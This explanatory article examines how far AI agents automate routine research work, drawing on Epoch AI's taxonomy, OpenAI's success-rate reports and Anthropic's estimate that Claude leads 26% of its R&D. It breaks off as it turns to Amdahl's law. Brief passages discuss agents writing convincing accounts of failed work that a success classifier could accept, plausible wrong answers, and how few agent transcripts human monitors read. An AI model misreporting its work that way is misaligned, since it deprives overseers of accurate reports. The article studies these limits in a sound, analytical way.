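# How far AI agents can automate routine research tasks

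## Research as a set of steps that can be delegated

Scientific and technical research consists largely of small tasks, such as searching the literature, cleaning a dataset, writing and fixing code, monitoring an experiment, and checking that a paper's references exist. Researchers now give many of these tasks to AI agents, which are language models that work through many steps on their own, using tools such as a code runner, files and web search. How much agents can automate matters to any laboratory short of time or money, and more widely because AI companies use agents to build the next generation of AI models. Much of the evidence comes from these companies, which also sell the agents, so readers need to know who measured a figure, and how, before relying on it.

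### What an agent does

A researcher who asks a chatbot how to clean a survey file and run a regression gets advice and perhaps some code, which the researcher must then copy, run and fix. An agent uses the same kind of language model, but with software that lets the model issue commands, receive the results and choose the next command. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) similarly defines agents as systems that use a language model for reasoning and add features such as working memory or tool use.

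Suppose a researcher asks an agent to clean a survey file and estimate how income varies with years of schooling, controlling for age and region. The agent might then take these steps.

1. It opens the file, lists the columns and finds entries such as "n/a" and "35k" in the income column.
2. It writes a script that turns those entries into numbers or blanks, removes duplicate respondents and blanks out impossible ages.
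3. It runs the script, gets an error because one region appears under two spellings, corrects the script and runs it again.
4. It fits the regression and compares the number of observations with the number of rows in the cleaned file.
5. It saves the data, the code and a table of coefficients, and writes a short summary.

The researcher gave one instruction, and the agent made a dozen or more small choices, several in response to things nobody knew when the work began. This is delegation, in which the agent does the work while a person remains responsible for the result. The trace log is the step-by-step record of the commands the agent ran, the files it opened and the results it got.

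### How finely to divide the work

Asking which parts of research an agent can do requires first dividing research into subtasks. A subtask is a piece of research work small enough to assign and judge separately, such as screening abstracts or restarting a failed run. The idea comes from economics. According to Owen's review of that literature, automation affects tasks rather than whole occupations, and it takes several forms: a machine may replace the worker on a task, make the worker faster at it, or lower the skill it requires.

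Owen, of the research group Epoch AI, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work. The tasks they described fell into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analyzing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. The participants thought writing prototype code, debugging and monitoring training runs would be easier to automate, and high-level planning and interpreting results would be harder. They disagreed about detailed planning, partly because some considered it more formulaic than others did.

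All eight expected the next five years of automation to centre on implementation, meaning coding and debugging. They agreed on little else. Two predicted that within those five years agents would build and run experiments from a plain-language description, while one of the sceptics called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. Two years later the optimists look nearer the mark, at least on coding. Anthropic's model Claude now writes more than 90% of the code that the company merges, according to Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. (A share of code is not a gain in productivity, so the sceptic's bound remains untested by that figure.)

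Eight interviews are too few for a full inventory of research tasks. The standard inventory of work in the United States is O\*NET, the Department of Labor's occupational database, which describes roughly 20,000 activities in more than 900 occupations. O\*NET's review of 19 major studies of AI and work found that most rely heavily on its data. But the database is too coarse for AI research. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) takes the occupation nearest to that of a researcher at a leading AI company, "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and quotes the first task on its list: "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software." That description covers both fixing a typing error in a script and designing a new chip, so nobody could give it a useful automation rating. The lack of detail is understandable, since the Department of Labor built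 O\*NET to cover an entire economy, and before language models existed.

Another problem is that many O\*NET tasks bundle several actions together. In *Where can AI be used?*, Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026) split the tasks into 15,989 "atomic" activities, each a verb with an object. For example, "Select banding methods to permit identification of chromosome pairs" contains "select method". This makes sorting easier but loses much of the laboratory detail. In *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) argue that an occupation is too broad a unit for judging an AI system, and that a component such as retrieval or summarization is too narrow, because finding documents is only part of investigating something. They settle on 18 activities in between, including analysis, inspection and troubleshooting.

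The right size for a subtask therefore depends on what the list of subtasks is for, since research has no natural units. Epoch AI wanted a list for tracking automation as it happens.

### Epoch AI's taxonomy, from category to task

The taxonomy covers AI research and development at frontier companies, which train the most capable models. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho compiled more than sixty tasks in six categories from earlier literature and brainstorming. The descriptions below follow OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which uses the same taxonomy to sort the company's own use of agents.

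- **Decide:** what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
- **Design:** research ideas and engineering specifications.
- **Build:** code and datasets.
- **Run:** training and evaluation runs, hardware, and the serving of models to users.
- **Analyze:** experiments, models, deployments and outside work.
- **Communicate:** findings, feedback, status and decisions.

Each category has inputs and outputs. For category 4, Run, the input might be a benchmark with its supporting software, and the output might be a set of final results. The three subcategories of Run are monitoring runs (4.1), keeping large clusters of machines healthy and busy (4.2), and keeping the service that answers users' requests stable (4.3).

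Monitoring can be divided into smaller tasks. In a training run, many chips work for days or weeks to adjust the numbers inside a model. Sometimes a machine fails, or the loss, which measures the model's error, suddenly jumps. Epoch AI describes subcategory 4.1 as watching runs in progress, catching problems as they emerge and fixing the run. Owen's interviewees had already named single tasks under nearly the same heading, including checking logs to follow training progress. The software prints the loss at regular intervals, and somebody has to notice when it stops falling or is no longer a valid number. A manager can assign that job to an agent for one night and find out in the morning whether it caught any faults, and how quickly.

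Epoch AI split a research task whenever it had parts that AI would plausibly take over at very different times. Noticing that a machine has failed and deciding whether a strange loss curve justifies abandoning an expensive run could well be automated years apart, so listing both under "monitoring" would hide the difference. Epoch AI also divided tasks more finely where they call for "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will acquire taste. It considered organizing the list by stage of model development but decided against it, partly because "writing code for experiments" would then appear under several stages.

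The rule is somewhat circular. The compilers needed a rough forecast of automation to draw up the list, and the list is supposed to improve such forecasts. This probably does little harm while the list is used to organize observations. It would do more harm if somebody treated the fraction of tasks automated as a measurement, since splitting one easy task into four would raise the fraction.

### The automation scale

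The compilers rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far they thought current AI automates it. The right-hand column gives invented examples, all about monitoring a training run overnight.

| Rating | Epoch AI's description, condensed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used; AI adds nothing | An engineer reads the logs every few hours |
| 1 | Marginal; occasionally convenient, but the work stays the same | The engineer asks a chatbot what an unfamiliar error code means |
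| 2 | Assists; speeds up parts while a human mostly drives and reviews everything | AI drafts a script that plots the loss; the engineer checks the script and reads the plots |
| 3 | Collaborates; does large chunks under close human direction | An agent collects logs from every machine and suggests a cause; the engineer settles the cause and plans the restart |
| 4 | Leads; completes most of the task from a high-level request while a human supervises and approves | Told to keep the run healthy, an agent finds the failed machine, prepares a restart and waits for approval |
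| 5 | Autonomous; works end to end with little or no human involvement | The agent restarts the run by itself and the engineer sleeps |

The important boundary is between levels 3 and 4. Up to level 3, a person coordinates the work and calls on AI for parts of it, while from level 4 the agent coordinates the work and the person approves it. Pistillo and colleagues, at the safety organization Apollo Research, have since adopted the scale as six "automation levels", and Anthropic rates its own research work with it, so the exact wording now has some importance.

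Epoch AI calls the ratings "quite subjective", and a similar exercise has the same limitation. In *ZGCM-1*, Jiyan He, Guang Liang and colleagues (2026) describe how they built a small open model with the help of agents. Nine core contributors each rated 11 kinds of work on a five-level scale, and the team then agreed on a level for each kind. Experimentation and monitoring was rated level 4, as was deployment engineering. The design of model architectures and the design of learning algorithms were both rated level 2, and no contributor rated either above 3. Owen's interviewees gave a similar order, with operational work ahead of conceptual work, which lends it some support. But the team points out that its ratings are impressions of its own workflow. The numbers on the two scales also aren't equivalent. A 5 on Epoch AI's scale requires an agent to finish a given task with little or no human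 involvement, whereas level 5 on the *ZGCM-1* team's scale requires AI to choose the research objectives as well.

The taxonomy is also a first draft. Its compilers ask for corrections and expect that some tasks are missing and others overlap. Epoch AI notes that the piece gives its authors' views, not necessarily the organization's. Even a perfect list would not measure how well AI agents can do the tasks on it.

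A more fundamental limit is that the list describes how people do AI research. Epoch AI gives the example of memos that summarize key takeaways. Human researchers need these memos, but agents that share information in some other way might not, and the task would then disappear without being automated. New tasks may also appear. If AI systems come to make progress in ways unlike current human research, a list of human tasks would not capture the change at all.

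The tasks also take up different amounts of a researcher's time. Pistillo and colleagues use Amdahl's law, a result from computing about processes in which only some stages get faster. If the work that takes up a share *p* of the time is done *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If *p* is 90%, the whole process can become at most ten times faster, however large *s* is, because the remaining tenth takes as long as before. Counting the automated tasks is not enough to work out *p*, since fifty of sixty tasks might take up most of a researcher's week or very little of it.

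### What makes a step routine

From here on, a research step is "routine" if it has a clear goal, a known procedure and a result that somebody can check. The regression in the opening example qualifies, and *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026) lists running regressions among the tasks that people can write down as explicit rules and whose outputs they can verify. Choosing the research question is not routine in this sense, even if a scientist does it often.

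A task can meet some of the three conditions without meeting the others. Owen's interviewees thought reliability was less crucial in debugging because a fix is easy to verify by running the program. They said monitoring is often repetitive but may need high reliability. The difference seems to be that a bad bug fix is usually obvious at once, while a fault missed during monitoring leaves nothing to inspect until the run has wasted a day of computing.

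Routine steps also contain judgment. In the survey file, one respondent reports forty working hours a week and no income. That could be a typing error, unpaid work on a family farm or a refusal to answer. The general procedure doesn't cover this case, but the cleaning script still has to handle the row somehow. If there are many such rows, the choice changes the regression coefficient, yet the table looks equally tidy either way. Hua and colleagues draw a related distinction between the visible output and the "work product", which includes the assumptions, source links and notes that the next person needs to check or continue the work. A routine step can produce a good output even when the rest of the work product is poor.

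Work can be regular without being routine. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standard expected of employees. The two leading models scored 65% on average. Epoch AI published a further test of six newer models in November 2026, and none met the employee standard. Epoch AI set that standard itself, and other employers might set a lower one. Planning a project recurs every few weeks in such an organization but has no known procedure, so these scores are a poor guide to how agents would do at a routine task such as reading logs.

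### Measuring what an agent finishes

An intervention is a point at which a person corrects or redirects an agent before it has finished. The unaided success rate is the share of delegated subtasks that an agent completes correctly with no intervention. If a researcher delegates 100 subtasks and 70 end correctly, but 30 of those needed an intervention, the success rate is 70% and the unaided success rate is 40%. Only the unaided rate gives an idea of how the agent would perform without supervision.

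An agent's success rate also falls when each subtask depends on the one before. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time, with independent errors and no checks between steps, it gets the whole chain right about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research automation, similarly warns against mistaking broad coverage of the research workflow for reliable autonomy.

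A different kind of measure, the time horizon, comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, or estimates how long they would need, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve of success against length. In a simple form the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

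where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* the time horizon, and β a number that sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. People often read a four-hour horizon as a promise that the model can handle four-hour tasks, which is far too generous. If β is 0.8, a model with that horizon reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 42 minutes. The hours are also human hours, and the agent may need far fewer.

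Researchers disagree about whether horizons measured on test tasks carry over to real research. Epoch AI objects that fine-tuning a small model on request is very different from running five projects at once in a million lines of code with no clear criterion of success. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, raise the same objection to capability benchmarks in general and propose tracking the extent of automation more directly. Naam (2026) estimated the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 80% success, Naam's benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam extrapolated the benchmark horizons from an index of general capability, so the exact ratios may be unreliable, but their direction supports Epoch AI's objection. Even METR's own evaluators, Kinniment, Shetty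 and colleagues (2026), find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure as they grow.

None of these measures covers visibility, which is how much of an agent's intermediate work a researcher sees. A rating of 4 on the automation scale requires a person to supervise and to approve outputs, but that person can approve an output without reading any of the trace log. Pistillo and colleagues expect the problem to grow as companies delegate more abstract work, until people no longer know how an agent reached a goal and eventually which goals it is pursuing. The survey file is a small example of the problem. The researcher receives a coefficient, a standard error and a paragraph of text, but may never open the log containing the line of the script that dropped every respondent with no income.

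## Coding, running and monitoring experiments at OpenAI

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, published two reports in 2026 on how its own researchers use agents. The first, subtitled *The view inside OpenAI*, came out on September 6, and the second, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, on November 18. The reports come close to the direct tracking of automation that Chan and colleagues propose, because they cover tasks that somebody at the company wanted done, such as repairing a script or watching a training run, rather than tasks designed as tests.

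OpenAI uses "researcher" to mean anyone in its research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The usage figures cover most of their work with agents but not all of it, because the tools keep changing.

### How OpenAI scores a session

A researcher might ask an agent to find out why an evaluation run produced no scores. To count this session, OpenAI needs to know what kind of work it was, how long a person would have taken, whether the agent succeeded and whether the researcher had to intervene. The company uses Epoch AI's taxonomy to classify the kind of work.

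The measure of a task's difficulty is an estimate of how long it would have taken a person. Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed real people when they introduced METR's time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, but that is hardly possible for thousands of everyday requests. For *How agents are transforming work* (2026), a June post about Codex users in general, OpenAI had a language model estimate the times from transcripts and advised readers to treat the results as "directional rather than exact". The bands in the research reports, such as two to four hours, are wide enough to absorb modest errors. But if the estimates are consistently too high, agents will seem capable of longer work than they are.

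An "agentic classifier" decides whether the session succeeded. Because the classifier is itself an agent, it can presumably read the conversation and also look for evidence of what happened next, such as whether the rerun produced scores. OpenAI applied it to tasks for which it could find a ground truth, meaning some fact that settles the outcome. The September charts leave out sessions with an uncertain outcome and any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

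### How often agents finish without help

OpenAI estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The estimates come from OpenAI's November report, which used an updated method, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

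The rates allow a rough estimate of the time horizon for real work at OpenAI. If three hours and six hours represent the two bands, METR's formula gives a horizon of about 54 minutes in March and about 2 hours 20 minutes in October. A curve with two parameters can always fit two points, so the calculation doesn't test the formula. The March result also lies outside both bands. Wijk and colleagues measured a horizon of around 110 minutes on test tasks for o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. If the October estimate is right, the agents of late 2026 do only slightly better on real work than o3 did on tests, which agrees with the gap that Naam found.

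Leaving out sessions with uncertain outcomes could make the published success rate much too high or too low. Suppose the classifier can determine the outcome of 60 of every 100 sessions and marks 46% of those, about 28, as successes. The true rate would be about 28% if all the other sessions failed and 68% if they all succeeded. The sessions left out are also unlikely to be a random sample. Running a repaired script shows whether it works, but an agent's theory about why a model got worse may stay unsettled for weeks. The published rates therefore probably reflect routine work more than the rest of research.

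The classifier also makes mistakes. Suppose it recognizes 90% of real successes but mislabels 15% of failures as successes. True success rates of 12% and 40% would then appear as 24% and 45%, close to the published figures for two-to-four-hour tasks. Both measured rates would be too high, but the real improvement would be 28 percentage points rather than the measured 21. Errors that changed over time would be a worse problem. Newer agents may write more convincing accounts of failed work, and if the classifier labeled more of those failures as successes, the measured success rate could rise without any real improvement.

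Agents often need help to succeed. OpenAI found in September that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention by a researcher. If that proportion still held in October, the 35% unaided success rate would imply an overall success rate above 70%. The proportion may well have fallen since, and an intervention can be anything from "use the other dataset" to an hour of explanation.

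### Watching a run and writing serving code

The unaided rate from August 1 to October 18 was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems but 25% for writing inference and serving code, EconoTimes reported. Inference means running a finished model to answer requests, and serving means doing this dependably for many users at once.

Monitoring closely fits the definition of a routine step. The loss and error messages arrive in a fixed format, the engineers know roughly what they should look like, and a failed machine usually has a known remedy. By contrast, an agent writing serving code can meet most of the requirements and still fail. The code has to fit into a large existing codebase, return the same answers as the code it replaces, use expensive chips efficiently, and cope with heavy traffic, which is hard to reproduce on a test machine.

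Human time may also be a poor measure of difficulty when the jobs differ this much. Four hours of monitoring and four hours of writing serving code would fall into the same band, but monitoring is largely waiting, which doesn't bore an agent, while writing the code may require dozens of decisions that depend on one another.

The gap could also come partly from the scoring. On many nights nothing goes wrong with a training run, and an agent that reports no problem is correct. In a hypothetical set of 100 runs, 70 of them without a fault, an agent that correctly reports no problem on those 70 and deals properly with only 9 of the 30 faulty runs scores 79%. OpenAI's classifier may treat runs without faults differently, but anyone planning to leave an agent in charge overnight would want to know its success rate on the faulty ones. Missed faults are also harder to find afterwards than code that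 crashes, so some may be counted as uncertain outcomes.

Owen's interviewees would have predicted the high rate for monitoring. The low rate for serving code is more surprising, since *ZGCM-1* rates deployment engineering as highly as monitoring. Scale may explain the difference, because *ZGCM-1* describes a small open model and OpenAI serves very large ones to the public. The two results are also hard to compare because *ZGCM-1* reports a team's impression of its own workflow, while OpenAI's rates come from a classifier's count.

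A lab might reasonably delegate serving code to agents despite their 25% success rate, because a reviewer or a test can reject bad code before users notice. Since a missed fault in a training run wastes computing time, the lab might still keep a person on monitoring, even with the agents' 79% success rate at that task.

### Why the rates rose

Better models are the obvious explanation for the rise between March and October, but OpenAI cautioned that researchers may also have changed what they assigned to agents. Such a change could raise the overall rate substantially even if agents did not improve. Suppose the only tasks are monitoring, with a fixed rate of 79%, and serving code, with a fixed rate of 25%. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of the tasks, the overall rate rises from about 30% to about 47%. The mix of tasks did change in a similar way. OpenAI found that between January and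 August the amount of text its agents produced grew in every category, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs.

In the same analysis, the mix of tasks researchers delegated also shifted toward longer and more high-level ones as the year went on, which should have lowered the success rate. Sorting tasks by how long they would take a human accounts for differences in length but not for differences in the kind of task. The changing mix could therefore have exaggerated the improvement or hidden part of it, and the overall rates aren't enough to tell which.

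People also learn how to delegate. After six months, a researcher knows which jobs agents tend to finish, and how to name the right file and describe the expected result. The success rate of delegated jobs therefore rises even if the model stays the same. This helps the laboratory, but it doesn't show that agents could do the tasks researchers have learned to keep for themselves.

Comparing March with October also means comparing somewhat different researchers doing somewhat different work. OpenAI's count of workweeks contributed to safety and alignment research grew by 77% from January through September. The company attributed this to new hires, staff moving into safety work and the aftermath of a July security incident. To isolate the agents' contribution, OpenAI could give the March and October models the same sample of tasks with the same instructions.

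Even a fair rate would cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. If they delegate a fifth of their work and agents complete half of that unaided, agents are doing a tenth of the work. Anthropic's index of the work that its model leads has a different basis, so its 26% is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 46%.

### How much work goes to agents

Use of agents grew faster than their success rates. The September column in this table gives figures for mid-August, and the spending in the November column is for October.

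| Measure | September report | November report |
|---|---|---|
| Daily agent use by the median researcher, at list prices | over $600 | $2,400 |
| Daily agent use at the 90th percentile, at list prices | over $7,000 | $23,000 |
| Agent runtime for each human workday, in eight-hour days | 3.1 | 5.7 |

Until June 2026, the research organization's agents together ran for fewer hours than its people worked. A daily runtime of 5.7 workdays per researcher is almost 46 hours, which is possible only because agents run in parallel. More than two thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI's September count of these peaks includes subagents, which other agents start, so a peak of four may come from a single request that an agent split into parts.

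An agent runtime of 5.7 workdays is not equivalent to 5.7 extra colleagues. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the earlier figure, 3.1, measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Slower agents also log more runtime, and a night spent rerunning a broken script adds as many hours as a night of useful experiments.

The dollar amounts are what an outside customer would pay for the same use, not what OpenAI pays. Emberson fitted a trend to the spending in an analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, and found the recent growth rate given in the title. The fourfold rise from mid-August to October roughly matches that rate. Some of the rise may come from staff using more expensive models. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that spending in OpenAI's September chart stayed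 near $150 a day into July and then climbed steeply to about $600, and he guessed that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI named a shift to more expensive models as one possible cause of rising values, along with more activity and changes in how the models and their software behave. Average runtime less than doubled while median spending quadrupled, which is consistent with such a shift, though an average and a median don't have to move together.

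Earlier OpenAI figures count tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI reported in a June post that the median user in its research department was producing 56 times as many output tokens as in November 2025. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, who are all OpenAI employees or paid contractors, give a figure of more than 50 times in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, the paper behind the post. Their count is probably accurate, since tokens are easy to count, but it doesn't measure whether the output was correct.

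Researchers are also running more experiments. In August 2026, the number per active experimenter reached its highest level since the data began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its computing power grew significantly over the same period, which would have increased the number of experiments even without agents. The November report lists experiments and changed lines of code under "Outputs". That seems generous, because an experiment that nobody needed only uses up resources. Elsewhere OpenAI is more careful and makes the same argument as Amdahl's law. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck, and it says that computing power may limit progress more as other bottlenecks ease.

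### What changed for the researchers

Some of the better evidence of automation at OpenAI is that researchers ask colleagues for technical help less often. Several teams have held office hours for researchers whose experiments wouldn't run. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions and now spends the time on other improvements to its systems. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help. As far as OpenAI knows, researchers did not take their questions to another channel run by people.

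No classifier had to judge these cases. Researchers who need a broken experiment to run would presumably go back to their colleagues if agents kept failing them. The decline could also have other causes, such as more reliable infrastructure or more private messages. An agent can also stop a researcher from asking colleagues by giving a plausible wrong answer, at least until the experiment fails again. But the decline fits what colleagues told OpenAI, that agents are especially good at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. This work is easier to check than much of research, because researchers can see whether a repair gets the experiment running.

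Agents contribute much less to deciding what to do. High-level planning accounts for a minimal fraction of their output tokens. Token counts exaggerate the difference, because a decision to cancel a project fits in one sentence, while the code for a project may run to thousands of lines. But OpenAI also says that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

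The researchers whom OpenAI interviewed for the November report criticized the agents' research judgment and what they called "AI slop", a common term for output that looks finished but is careless or empty. These problems differ from the failures in the success statistics, because a script can run correctly and count as a success even if the next person finds it bloated and hard to change. An agent can also produce all the requested charts and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. If the classifier looks only at whether the agent did what the researcher asked, it will count a good deal of slop as success.

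The Rundown AI reports that interviewees credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped generate key insights for pretraining its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model.) One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. These are recollections about a sample of ideas, and it is hard to say afterwards who thought of what. Still, they suggest that the small share of tokens spent on planning is a poor guide to how much agents influence planning.

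OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about how much they would give up to keep frontier coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, for three months of access, 40% of its headcount. The headcount answer gives a rough estimate of productivity: if 60 people with agents do as much work as 100 without them, each person with agents does the work of about 1.7 people. The factor is lower if a team that loses 40% of its people loses less than 40% of its output, which is likely in a laboratory short of chips. The question was hypothetical, but the estimate of 1.7 comes from people who use the agents, and it is far lower than 5.7.

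### The "automated research intern"

OpenAI announced in its September report that it had met a public goal. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, had predicted that by September 2026 OpenAI would have an AI assistant able to do research at the level of an intern, with a more capable AI researcher to follow by March 2028. *OpenAI Reveals Roadmap to 2028*, an online account of Altman's announcement, describes the intern as a system that could significantly speed up researchers' work through massive computation. The 2028 researcher was to complete large research projects independently.

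In September 2026 OpenAI defined the intern as software that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. By its own measurements, OpenAI had reached that goal. The evidence, described above, was wider use, more code and experiments, longer and more complex tasks, and rising success rates.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI chose the target and the definition and did the measuring itself. The article adds that most of the evidence concerns spending. OpenAI also sells Codex, so it has a commercial reason to report that the tool works. But it published unflattering figures too, including the 25% for serving code and the interventions in more than half of successful long tasks. Selective reporting is possible, but these figures don't look like a result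 of it.

The definition is the weaker point because it contains no success rate. A system that completes a three-day task once in ten attempts "can" carry it out. Human direction leaves room for interventions, which is reasonable because human interns need correcting too. But the success rates of 46% and 35% are for tasks of at most eight hours, about one working day. Extending the October curve to 24 working hours, or three days, gives an unaided success rate of about 18%, though this is far beyond the data and the real figure could be quite different. A rate of 18% would be enough to meet the definition, especially with a researcher helping, but too low for anyone to assign a three-day task and expect to find it finished on the third day.

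OpenAI made a weaker claim about speeding up research than some of its coverage did. *Fortune* presented the acceleration as fact in its headline, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI wrote that its findings were consistent with the impression, shared by many of its staff, that agents are meaningfully accelerating research. It also warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with its measures of usage, code and experiments.

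## The share of research work that Claude leads at Anthropic

OpenAI's success rates cover only the tasks that its researchers chose to delegate. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tried to measure the share of all its AI research and development in which Claude does most of the work. Anthropic published the first results in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The share was about 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February.

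### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into 542 categories, 378 at the most detailed level. Claude then researched how staff do each kind of task and how much they use AI, and a separate Claude model rated the task on Epoch AI's automation scale.

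"Leads" means level 4 on that scale, at which a person only supervises and approves. For example, when an engineer reports a broken data pipeline, Claude finds the fault, writes and tests a repair, and then asks whether to deploy it. This is level 4 because a person makes the final decision. If Claude deployed the repair by itself, the task would be at level 5. Anthropic found no work at level 5 in August. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, so at least 64% was at level 3, which the scale calls "collaborates".

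The share of tasks above a threshold can jump even when the work changes gradually. If engineers had to correct Claude three times during a typical repair in February and once in August, a rater might reasonably say that Claude "collaborates" in February and "leads" in August. Many kinds of task could cross that line within a few months of each other. The share did rise from 1% to 26% by Anthropic's definition, but that rise probably exaggerates how much an engineer's day changed. The task list also dates from July. If Anthropic applied it to February as well, the list would omit jobs that people had since dropped and include jobs that exist only because agents made them easy.

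Claude's role in the rating is harder to assess. No panel of staff would want to rate 378 kinds of task every month, so it makes sense to automate some of the rating. But work records are a more reliable guide to what people asked for than to how much they had to fix afterwards. If both Claude models tend to accept an agent's confident status report without checking it, using a separate model as the rater won't remove the error. People could rate a random sample of the same tasks, and how often they agreed with Claude would show how far to trust its other ratings. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, partly to monitor figures like these.

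The definition of level 4 also depends on how closely people supervise. In August, according to IT之家, Anthropic's real-time monitoring system blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of them reach a human reviewer. These reviews are not the only human supervision, since engineers also see the results of work they requested, but people clearly don't read most of the trace logs.

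### Open-ended tasks and the choice of the next step

The index estimates how much work Claude leads, not how well Claude does it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives more evidence on quality. It sorts coding sessions into four levels of difficulty, from trivial tasks to open-ended problems, for which the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. A Claude judge counts a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted and needed no corrections. On open-ended problems, the success rate rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026.

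In one of those problems, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tested one environment setting at a time, found the debugging flag responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days.

The problem was open-ended because nobody knew the cause, but anyone could see whether the jobs had stopped crashing. The answer to a question such as "Is this line of research worth another month?" is much harder to check. The 76% is therefore weaker evidence about research judgment than the label "open-ended" suggests. It is also not directly comparable with OpenAI's 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks, because Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are and OpenAI sorts them by length.

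Claude does especially well when the goal and scoring method are set in advance. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so the results don't imply that real training runs would become 52 times faster.

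In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much they closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed the experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

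To test judgment more directly, Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various Claude models only the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

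The 64% covers only moments when the researcher was already known to have chosen badly, so it doesn't measure how often Claude beats researchers in general. Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models beat the researcher only about 20% of the time. In a session with equal numbers of both kinds of moment, the models would win 42% of the time on average, so a researcher who always took their advice would do worse than one who always ignored it. Advice could still help a lot if the researcher knew when to ask for it. The judging was also limited, because the judge could see the result of the researcher's choice but had to guess the result of the model's.

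### Review as the new constraint

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a March poll, the median estimate among its research staff was that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would without it. Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have attempted. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but that estimate doesn't mean that the company's planned research moved four years ahead.

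A Claude reviewer now checks every proposed code change at Anthropic for bugs and security flaws before it merges. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. That is a good result, since engineers had already missed those bugs, but the figure doesn't account for the time they would have spent on false alarms. Human review has become a bottleneck, and Anthropic's staff also have more new ideas and tools than they can pursue.

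### What Amdahl's law implies for the 26%

Anthropic explains the bottleneck with Amdahl's law, under which the part of the work that doesn't get faster limits how much faster the whole can get. The same law shows how much time the 26% could save.

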